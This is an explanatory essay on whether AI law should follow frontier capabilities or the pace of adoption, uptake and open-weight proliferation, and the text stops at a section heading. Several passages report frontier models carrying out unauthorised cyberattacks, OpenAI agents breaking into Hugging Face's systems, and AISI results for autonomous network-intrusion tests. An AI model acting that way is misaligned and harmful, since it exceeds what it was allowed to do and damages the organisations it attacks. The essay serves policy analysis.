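# Should AI regulation track the capability frontier or the pace of real-world diffusion?

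## What does it mean for AI regulation to track the frontier or diffusion?

AI regulation consists of the laws and official rules that govern how companies build and sell artificial intelligence and how people and organisations may use it. Most of it is new. In the United States, state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for legislators (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The bills cover topics as different as deepfakes, biased decision software and AI systems that escape their developers' control.

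AI models improve within months, while hospitals, firms and public bodies take years to work them into what they do. Some researchers and policymakers hold that the law must keep pace with the most capable models. Others hold that it should keep pace with diffusion, the spread of AI through society. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing the steps by which a model gets from a developer's computers into ordinary use, because lawmakers can regulate at any of these steps.

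### From training to routine use

A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic starts by training a model, running huge quantities of text and other data through specialised chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until it predicts the data well. Further training then shapes how the model reasons and answers. Lawmakers can regulate at this stage by basing rules on the number of arithmetic steps, known as floating-point operations, that training takes. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, covers those trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its strictest duties for developers with $500 million or more in revenue. The European Union's AI Act presumes a "systemic risk" above 10^25, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

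Once training ends, a developer can use the model inside the company before anyone outside has seen it, which is called internal deployment. Much of this use is writing software, including software for the next AI products. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Mike Sexton (2026) reported that AI had written nearly all the code of two products, Claude Cowork and OpenAI Codex. A rule about a model's release does not cover internal deployment. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed a law that could. It would apply to any company whose yearly spending on AI research, or on computing power, passes a set amount. Its duties could extend to conduct inside the company, such as how it guards secret algorithms or watches for sabotage by insiders.

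The company then releases the model, either by giving the public or chosen customers access to it or by publishing the weights so that anyone can download and run it (an open-weight model). Governments can require tests or a licence before release. The developer can withdraw the model later if it still controls access, but withdrawal is nearly impossible once other people have the weights.

Most people use a model only inside a product, such as a chatbot, a code editor or a legal research tool. A rule can address the product's design, as California's SB 243 does for companion chatbots. Products also change what a model can do. Sexton describes "harnesses", software that connects a model to a computer's other functions so that it can carry out tasks by itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024 that works through a problem before answering, performs better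 on many tasks when it has more computing time per question. A system's capability therefore depends on more than its training.

The last step is routine use, such as when a bank uses a model to help decide on loans or a hospital uses one to help treat patients. Rules for this step usually apply to a particular sector and often predate AI. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices whether or not they contain a model, and Massachusetts limits how its police may use facial recognition.

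Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the same path into four broader stages in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). The stages are invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use them), adoption (one person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the social process by which adoption rises). A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, gives an example for lawyers: the next large language model is an invention, a better research tool built on it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to take up the tool en masse is diffusion. The scheme has no separate stage for internal deployment, and some of the disagreement described below is about how much that stage matters.

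### Frontier, harm and the pacing problem

The capability frontier is the most that any existing AI model can do at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. A frontier model is one at or near that limit. Sexton counted seven in May 2026, each from a different company, and the list changes with each new generation of models. Outsiders have an incomplete view of the frontier because the most capable model may be one that only its developer's staff can use.

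Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of vital systems or the loss of human control over AI. California legislators tried to define such harm in SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. It targeted "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The dollar threshold is fairly low, since one large software outage can cost more.

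Everyday harm is harm to individuals or groups from AI in ordinary use, such as a wrongful refusal of credit, a fraud, or a dangerous conversation with a chatbot. "Everyday" refers to the setting, and the harm can be severe. Curl and Rozenshtein cite parents who began to warn about chatbots after their teenage sons died by suicide. Most of the harms they survey are everyday harms, including disinformation, bias, loss of privacy, and lost jobs. Their category of security threats fits only partly, because it ranges from mass-produced scam emails to biological weapons.

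The pacing problem is the tendency of law to change more slowly than the technology it governs. The legal scholar Gary Marchant described it well before the current wave of AI, in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). He argues that technology is accelerating while oversight is, if anything, slowing down, because legislatures deadlock, agencies struggle to rewrite their rules and courts take years. As a result, some problems fall under outdated rules and others under no meaningful rules at all. Both sides of this debate accept that the problem is real. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, write that slow regulation would cause trouble even if the spread never sped up.

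### The two views

The case for tracking the frontier is that a model can be dangerous as soon as it exists. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid is a danger however few firms use it, and a legislature that waits for the first disaster will act too late. Sexton adds that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which shortens each development cycle and leaves policymakers less time to influence the result. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier regulation is valuable largely because it should help the public and the government detect dangerous properties as they emerge and plan for them beforehand. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies were warning of catastrophe. Zoë Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, argued that Congress should therefore move unusually fast, since industries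 seldom lobby for their own regulation. After that November's elections, Rob Wiblin went further in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, suggesting that the next two years might be the most important there will ever be for AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour tracking diffusion, think AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it, and only secondarily when companies develop it. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, describes a long causal chain between a gain in capability and an effect on society, with many points where individuals, organisations and governments can step in. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, as they did with electricity. They therefore think regulators should concentrate on how people use AI and build resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm wherever it starts. They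 do not use "normal" to mean minor, and they present their forecast as a median outcome, not a certainty. The essay leaves out military AI, and it supports some duties on developers, notably transparency.

The two positions disagree about whether anything outside the model, such as a cautious institution, a hardened computer network or a shortage of laboratory materials, can still prevent a new capability from causing serious harm. The dispute does not depend on the speed of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if capabilities keep improving rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it.

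### Scope, timing and revision

"Regulation should track the frontier" can be a claim about what a rule covers, when lawmakers make it, or how often they revise it. People often argue about all three at once, but someone can accept one without accepting the others.

AI laws differ in scope. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, while California's SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk from frontier models. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that the media describe both as landmark AI legislation, though the two laws cover almost none of the same subjects. Either kind of law leaves gaps if its scope is narrow. Sexton points out that rules for models will miss agent products such as Codex, which combine a model with other software and carry risks of their own. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating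 AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, accept that laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but call them "wholly incomplete" for problems such as corporate surveillance and market concentration, which AI inherits from older digital markets.

Timing is the choice between regulating before a harm appears and regulating after it. Early rules require lawmakers to predict the harm, and the more uses a technology has, the more likely they are to predict badly or ban too much. Late rules rest on evidence, but some people have already been harmed by then. The Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI (2026), calls this the dilemma of regulating too early or waiting too long. It proposes "radical optionality", in which government preserves its room to choose so that it can respond as the technology changes. This approach favours building the capacity to act early and leaving binding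 rules for later.

Tracking can mean revising an existing rule as AI changes. A computing-power threshold that covers a handful of models when lawmakers write it may cover many more a few years later. Sexton cites projections by Epoch AI, a research group, that 239 models will exceed California's 10^26 threshold by 2030, up from a handful in mid-2025. A threshold can also miss capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini, a small version of o1, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly fell below the threshold. The EU's law lets officials adjust its threshold. Lawmakers could instead revise rules as AI use spreads. An article in JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, describes hypothetical statutes that adjust themselves, with accuracy requirements that take account of how many workers rely on the AI and tolerate fewer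 errors in medicine than in the arts.

The three can therefore differ within a single law. Congress could confine a statute to the largest developers, pass it before any disaster, and still tie the strictness of its duties to the number of people who use their products. Such a law would track the frontier in deciding whom to cover, but its duties would change with diffusion.

### Two cases, two speeds

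A hospital might spend four years adopting a diagnostic tool, because it has to test the tool on its own patients, connect it to the records system, train staff and settle who answers for mistakes. Those years are useful to regulators because the faults of such tools tend to show up on the wards. Epic, which makes hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but, as Narayanan and Kapoor recount, missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer in testing but didn't help in practice. A sensible rule here covers the tool's use on patients, and regulators can revise it as hospitals report results.

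A model might be able to find unknown flaws in widely used software on the day its training ends. One person with access, possibly an employee of the developer, could then use it without a hospital board's approval or any change in workflow. Something close to this had happened by spring 2026, when, Sexton reports, Anthropic and OpenAI judged their latest models so effective at attacking and defending computer systems that they limited access to selected organisations, to speed up the repair of flaws. By the end of that year, frontier models had also carried out cyberattacks that nobody had authorised, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. A rule that took effect only at release or in routine use would come late for a model like this. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that finding flaws tends to help defenders more than attackers, so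 such a model makes a strong case for urgency but doesn't prove that the right rule is a limit on the model.

The differences between the two cases apply to harms generally. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that prevention matters more when a harm is hard to reverse, and may be essential when a harm happens too fast for a remedy to arrive in time. Context also matters. A model drafting a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so a rule on the model would either block honest work or fail to stop fraud. It is better to act downstream, through email filters and browser protections. These factors don't neatly separate catastrophic risks from everyday harms. A deepfake that goes viral in the last days of an election campaign needs no frontier model, yet it spreads too fast for any court to stop, while some catastrophic risks may build up only as vital systems come to depend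 on AI.

The first questions are therefore how fast each kind of diffusion happens, whether slow adoption gives lawmakers time to act, which catastrophic risks require wide adoption, and whether consumer chatbots have already spread too fast. The practical questions that follow also affect the choice of pace. They cover how to measure adoption, how long it takes to pass a law, which legal triggers and emergency powers are available, and what effect short timelines to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most cognitive work) would have.

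## Which kinds of diffusion are there, and how fast is each?

In debates about the pace of AI law, "diffusion" means at least three things. Uptake is how many people use AI products, and how much. A new model can reach millions of people within days. Integration is how far organisations have rebuilt their work and decisions around AI, which may take a factory or hospital decades. Proliferation is how many developers, states and individuals can obtain a given capability. On recent evidence, open-weight models match a capability roughly four to seven months after closed models first show it. The word also has a geographic meaning in US export policy. The Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration abandoned that May, limited how many advanced chips companies could sell to different groups of countries.

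### Uptake

A company can offer a new model to most of its customers almost at once, but people take longer to form habits of using it. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it began with a limited set of organisations and planned to reach subscribers on four ChatGPT plans "over the coming days". In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a study that found 40% of American adults using generative AI by August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But most of the AI users used it rarely, so it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Personal computers were also expensive, whereas trying a chatbot cost little or nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor think generative AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC did when measured by hours of use.

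Uptake matters most for harms that arise in a person's own use of a product, such as a dangerous conversation with a chatbot. These harms can occur without any decision by an employer or public body, and the number of people at risk grows with the number of users and the hours they spend. Legislators who want rules for companion chatbots therefore base their case on uptake.

### Integration

Organisations move more slowly because they have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting things like crime, insurance risk or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used the kind of model behind today's chatbots. They think the main reason is safety, since it is harder to foresee how a complex model will behave outside testing.

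Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained much from it only when they redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet similar obstacles. Much of what an organisation knows exists only in its employees' heads, and privacy concerns limit what it will share with an AI company, so each sector, and sometimes each firm, has to learn for itself how to use AI.

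Some industries change faster than others. Sexton's report that AI had written nearly all the code of two AI products suggests that software developers have changed much of how they work in a few years. A forecast for the whole economy can therefore be right on average but underestimate how fast the industry that builds AI is changing.

Integration is the relevant pace for wrongful refusals of credit, missed diagnoses, lost jobs and the growing dependence of vital systems on AI, because these harms arise only when an organisation puts a model into its routine work. Narayanan and Kapoor base their claim that society has decades to adapt mainly on the pace of integration.

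### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Proliferation can happen without either of the other two. It depends on how much it costs to reproduce a capability and on whether someone who has it will share it.

The cost of training a model is the number of arithmetic operations it takes divided by the number that a dollar buys. Better training methods reduce the operations needed for a given result, and better chips increase the number a dollar buys. If methods halve the operations while chips double the operations per dollar, the cost falls to a quarter. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of these savings. The access effect is that, over time, more actors can afford to train a model of a given ability. The performance effect is that the richest developers can build better models than before, so they can keep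 their lead even as the capabilities behind them become cheaper.

Distillation reduces the cost further. A developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers and gains some of the stronger model's ability without paying for all the work that produced it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, mentions distillation as one way Chinese and open-model companies might compete with the leaders.

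Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24, or roughly 86 times fewer, and scored slightly higher on Epoch's general capability index. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, and the margins of error on the two scores overlap, so the exact ratio is unreliable. Still, on these estimates Grok 4 exceeds both California's and the EU's computing-power thresholds, while a model of similar ability released six months later falls below both.

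Running a capable model gets cheaper too. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the prices of two models on cybersecurity tasks that both could solve every time. The closed model Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 at advertised prices.

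Falling costs affect policies with fixed-capability targets more than those with frontier targets, a distinction Helen Toner draws in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A government that wants to know how close companies are to AGI has a frontier target. It can watch the largest and most expensive training runs, and there will always be few of them. A government that wants to stop a novice from hacking a power grid has a fixed-capability target, because the danger begins at a certain level of ability. As costs fall, it has more people and machines to watch every year. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

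Her distinction complicates the idea of tracking the frontier. A rule that covers only the most capable models will cover a dangerous capability when it first appears. But if the rule's threshold rises with the frontier, it will no longer cover that capability a year later, when many more people can obtain it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure proliferation by the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a given level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Open weights are a good marker of wide availability because the developer can no longer monitor or ban users. In AISI's tests, the safeguards in recent open models provided little protection.

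In May 2026 Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. In July AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, on cyber tasks only. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October), the newest estimate, reports that lag for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Epoch's separate cyber index.

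| Published | Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months |
| December 2025 | AISI | Overall gap, using outside data | 4 to 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
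| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't show a clear trend. AISI thinks the cyber lag has narrowed from the six to ten months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's July range, so the lag could have widened again, or the two groups could just be testing different things. Epoch built its cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well a model can exploit a known weakness, while AISI used 70 short tasks covering several skills, plus longer simulated attacks on whole networks.

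AISI's own results varied with the kind of test. On the short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated attacks, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the attack results less weight because it had fewer of them. But a real intrusion is closer to the long simulated attacks than to the short tasks, so the longer lag may be the better guide for this kind of harm.

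Open models can also be only a few months behind closed ones and still be less capable than the best of them. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, with a score of 51 on a widely used index. The best closed model at that time scored 60. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks when it came out, but that it was still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. That is some reason to doubt Uren (2026), who argued in June that open-weight advances had made moot the debate over restricting Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the leading cyber model that spring.

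All of these estimates are based on past data. AISI warns that its figure doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. The lag also starts from the closed models that researchers could test, so it leaves out any time a developer uses a model internally before anyone else sees it.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner suggests that governments treat the lag as time to prepare. She calls it an adaptation buffer, the period between when people can clearly see a dangerous capability coming and when it becomes widely available. It often begins when a frontier model first shows the capability, but it can begin earlier with good forecasting. During the buffer, society knows roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen its defences.

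In cybersecurity, this could mean helping power and water companies improve their security, building the newest models into defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Against biological weapons, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She offers these as illustrations and says she is an expert in neither field. She argues more broadly that many useful measures involve no AI, and that state governments, companies and individuals can take them without waiting for an international treaty.

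*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had argued earlier that controlling which systems developers build and how those systems spread becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. It urged governments to also work on reducing the damage that a given capability does at a given level of diffusion. Toner adds that the time for this work is limited, because each capability has its own buffer, which runs out.

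Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release or by detecting dangerous capabilities sooner. Toner supports modest delays, such as keeping frontier models private for a time, but opposes trying to restrict access indefinitely. She admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly or if several threats arrive together. She doesn't apply the idea to the risk that AI systems themselves escape human control, because humanity has no experience of adapting to machines more capable than people.

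Developers have tried to use the buffer by giving defenders access first. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, gave the chosen organisations time to repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. OpenAI has since staged access by function as well as by customer. Astra is available to general users, but it refuses many cyber requests, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra did not refuse every request, determined users may gain some of the capability before any open-weight model has it.

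Finding flaws early helps only if organisations install the fixes. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

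There isn't yet a good measure of how much defenders have gained from staged access. So many critical vulnerabilities were disclosed in the same month that people began to call it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) saw this as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise, though he thought the strain on emergency responders might be a sign that the system was working. One would expect a surge in disclosures if defenders were finding flaws faster, but also if there were more attackers.

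### One network attack, three kinds of diffusion

AISI's tests allow a comparison of all three meanings of diffusion for a single capability, the ability to break into a company's network without human help. One of its simulations, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert around 20 hours.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's 32-step hacking test. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version later succeeded in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April, finished in 3 of 10, so a second company had the capability within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took GPT-5.5's result as a sign that the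 gains weren't confined to one family of models. Neither of the two open-weight models in AISI's July comparison finished. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a strong closed model for 11 steps and then stalled.

AISI then built a harder test, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the median cost of a success at $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. The price of this capability had therefore fallen by about 60% before any other developer was known to have it.

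The tests have limits because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and no human team defended the network. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reported that a technical error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reported that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably breach any well-defended organisation. But he also thought that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

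Uptake gives almost no information about this danger. Many people could use Astra soon after its launch, but the public version refuses most requests for help with an attack. One competent attacker with an unrestricted model is more dangerous than a million people drafting emails.

Integration matters for defenders. Haigh advised organisations to repair flaws within hours instead of days, monitor their systems continuously, and disconnect old equipment they can't protect. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new. Many organisations have had it for years without fully acting on it, and better attack software doesn't give them more staff or newer equipment.

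Proliferation determines how much time there is to respond. According to Fakti, AISI says that comparable capabilities may appear in open-weight models in 2027. This is consistent with Epoch's lag of six to seven months, which would end around spring 2027 if counted from Astra's release in September 2026. A commentary that RUSI, a British defence think tank, published after Mythos described a class of capability "likely to diffuse" rather than a single model that could be contained. Its evidence included a Chinese security company's reported progress with its own system.

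### When slow integration is mistaken for slow proliferation

One could argue that lawmakers have time to wait because dangerous AI capabilities will take decades to spread. The evidence would be that electricity took 40 years to change factories, hospitals still rely on old statistical methods, and AI accounts for a small share of working hours.

The argument's premises are about integration, but its conclusion is about proliferation. Someone who downloads a model to attack a hospital can skip the testing and training that slow the hospital's own adoption of AI. The argument holds only if the harm cannot happen until organisations adopt the model, which is true of a biased lending system but not of a network intrusion.

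Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument about misuse is better than this, since it relies mainly on strong defences rather than slow adoption by criminals. But a legislator who treats their estimate of how long AI will take to spread through the economy as the time available to prepare for AI-assisted hacking could be wrong by decades. Showing that proliferation is slow requires evidence about proliferation itself, such as open-weight models that keep failing partway through long attacks, or that fall further behind the frontier. AISI's July results provide a little such evidence, but they would support a delay of only months or perhaps a few years.

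Conversely, a short lag between frontier and open-weight models is weak evidence that mass unemployment is near, because an open-weight model can match the frontier after six months without any factory having reorganised to use it.

The two speeds also interact, because the defenders are mostly organisations. Henry Papadatos, a critic of open-sourcing dangerous capabilities, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. If a hospital needs a year to replace its vulnerable systems, a six-month buffer will run out before the work is done.

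## Why might slow adoption give the law time to adapt?

In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that lawmakers have time to adapt because organisations that make high-stakes decisions, such as hospitals and insurers, are slow to hand those decisions to AI.

### The argument

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new AI method goes through several stages before it affects society, and that each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan gives an example from programming in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference. Researchers develop language models, companies build code editors on them, and some people begin to make simple apps. People's habits change only later, and eventually most people may expect software made just for them. A better language model can arrive within months without speeding up this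 change in habits.

Turning a model into a dependable product also takes time. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. But that took more than two decades, because companies could expand each round of driving only as far as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor call the general problem the capability-reliability gap, meaning that a system may be able to do a task but not reliably enough for anyone to depend on it.

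They argue that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it. A model that misreads X-rays harms no patient until a hospital relies on it. If they are right, legislators only have to keep up with organisations' adoption of AI, which is slower than AI research.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm, because of the safety testing, unwritten knowledge and reorganisation described earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that institutions can therefore find failures while they affect few people and change the rules before use becomes widespread.

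The argument depends on all of these steps. Even for harms that appear only after adoption, the extra years won't lead to better rules if nobody is monitoring those harms.

### How good is the evidence that adoption is slow?

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical case is factory electrification, which took 40 years to bring its benefits. This is only one precedent, and AI is easier to adopt in some ways. Electric power often required a new building, whereas a company can give its staff a chatbot in an afternoon.

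The newsletter AI as Normal Technology replies that instant availability removes only one obstacle to adoption and has probably made diffusion only slightly faster. On its account, diffusion feels much faster because everyone now has to decide about AI at the same time. In the 1990s, people could put off deciding about the internet until they could afford a computer, and by then many had tried it at work or at a friend's house. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

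But their own account of what happened next weakens this example. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a feature that chose the model for the user, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. One company had changed a default, so millions of people didn't have to learn anything new. Some obstacles to adoption may therefore disappear suddenly, particularly in consumer products.

A 2024 study of ordinary work found wide but light use of generative AI among American adults. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the hours involved correspond to a gain in labour productivity of between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes their comparison with the personal computer and argues that search engines, social media and smartphones, which took off within years, are closer parallels. It adds that a survey of adults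 leaves out companies that connect a model directly to their own software, and probably misses the heaviest users. The objection about companies is a good one, since a model that sorts insurance claims automatically adds nothing to any worker's reported hours. The figures are also from 2024.

For higher-stakes decisions about individuals, Narayanan and Kapoor report that organisations still mostly use decades-old statistical methods. They attribute the delay mainly to safety, and Epic's sepsis tool shows why caution is sensible, because it missed most cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. But old methods may survive simply because human behaviour is hard to predict and more complex models do little better. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about forecasting elections, where they think much of the error is unavoidable. If new methods offered little, we can't infer from the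 slow switch to them how fast organisations will adopt AI that is plainly better than what they have.

Medicine is a better test because chatbots offer doctors something new. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but this isn't clear evidence of rapid adoption in a dangerous setting because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, the figure includes transcribing dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider even this use sensible, since an unreliable assistant can still catch errors. I count the survey as moderate support for their view, though it shows only one year of change.

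Lawmakers are also partly responsible for the speed limits on adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor note that regulation often enforces the caution they describe, through the Food and Drug Administration in the United States and the AI Act in Europe. If a government repealed those rules because adoption was slow, adoption might speed up.

### Do lawmakers use the time?

In Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, regulators used the extra time well in one industry and badly in another. With self-driving cars, American officials set standards, gathered evidence and could revoke a company's licence. Waymo, which expanded cautiously, became the market leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think the companies' safety records helped cause these results, although four companies are a small sample.

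Social media went differently. Its feeds use a kind of AI to choose what people see, and companies competed to make them more engaging while regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor say regulators were slow because the harm was hard to trace. A car crash has a time, a place and a manufacturer, but researchers still dispute how social media feeds affect their users. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

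A harm's visibility may therefore matter as much as how slowly the technology spreads. A biased lending system could take ten years to reach most banks, and regulators could still miss the bias if nobody compared its decisions about similar borrowers. An obvious harm may lead to a rule within months, but usually only after it has occurred. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that led to new curbs on trading. Automated trading is thought to have played a part in the collapse.

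In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes it as normal for regulation to lag behind industry. Meatpacking and coal mining, for example, went through a period of "safety chaos" before regulators imposed order. These cases support the claim that institutions eventually adapt, but the later rules do little for people harmed in the meantime.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

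Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect experts to agree about how dangerous AI is. They also distrust basing policy on estimates of the probability of catastrophe, because there are no similar past events or precise models from which to derive them. They therefore look for policies that would still be useful if their own assumptions are wrong.

One such policy is to reduce the uncertainty. Governments could fund research into how criminals actually use AI, about which little is known, and require companies to report failures. They could also tell researchers what evidence would help officials decide. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements for developers and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers.

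They take the idea of resilience from Gary Marchant, the legal scholar who described the pacing problem, and his co-author Stevens. Marchant and Stevens argue that officials can't reliably assess the risks of a technology like AI before people use it, and that lawsuits afterwards have limits because it is often unclear who caused the harm. Resilience includes early warning systems, help for developers who want to use AI to find flaws in their own software, and support for institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press.

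Where they want rules, they mostly want them on use. A developer can't foresee every setting in which someone will use a general-purpose model, so it can't be responsible for preventing every harm. Rules on use can still be too broad. A law that labels all of insurance "high-risk" treats software that reads scanned forms the same as software that rejects claims. Rules can also speed up adoption. A US statute of 2000 made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped online commerce, and registrations of small drones rose rapidly after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules in 2016.

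They reject nonproliferation, meaning policy that limits how many actors can obtain a capability, such as requiring licences to build powerful models or banning the publication of their weights. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that criminals can ignore a licensing rule. Like Toner, they expect enforcement to become more intrusive as training gets cheaper.

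They also think nonproliferation leaves society more vulnerable if it fails. If a few companies supply every hospital and bank, a flaw in one model affects every customer that uses it, much as computer worms once spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. And a government that has relied on keeping a model secret may have no other defence ready if someone steals the weights.

The hardest choice is whether to encourage open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that doing so would spread power and strengthen defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend encouraging these models cautiously for now and being ready to change course. But governments can't reverse this policy the way they could a subsidy, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Someone who thinks there is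 a modest chance that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong could accept almost all of their programme and still reject this recommendation.

### When is an intervention extraordinary?

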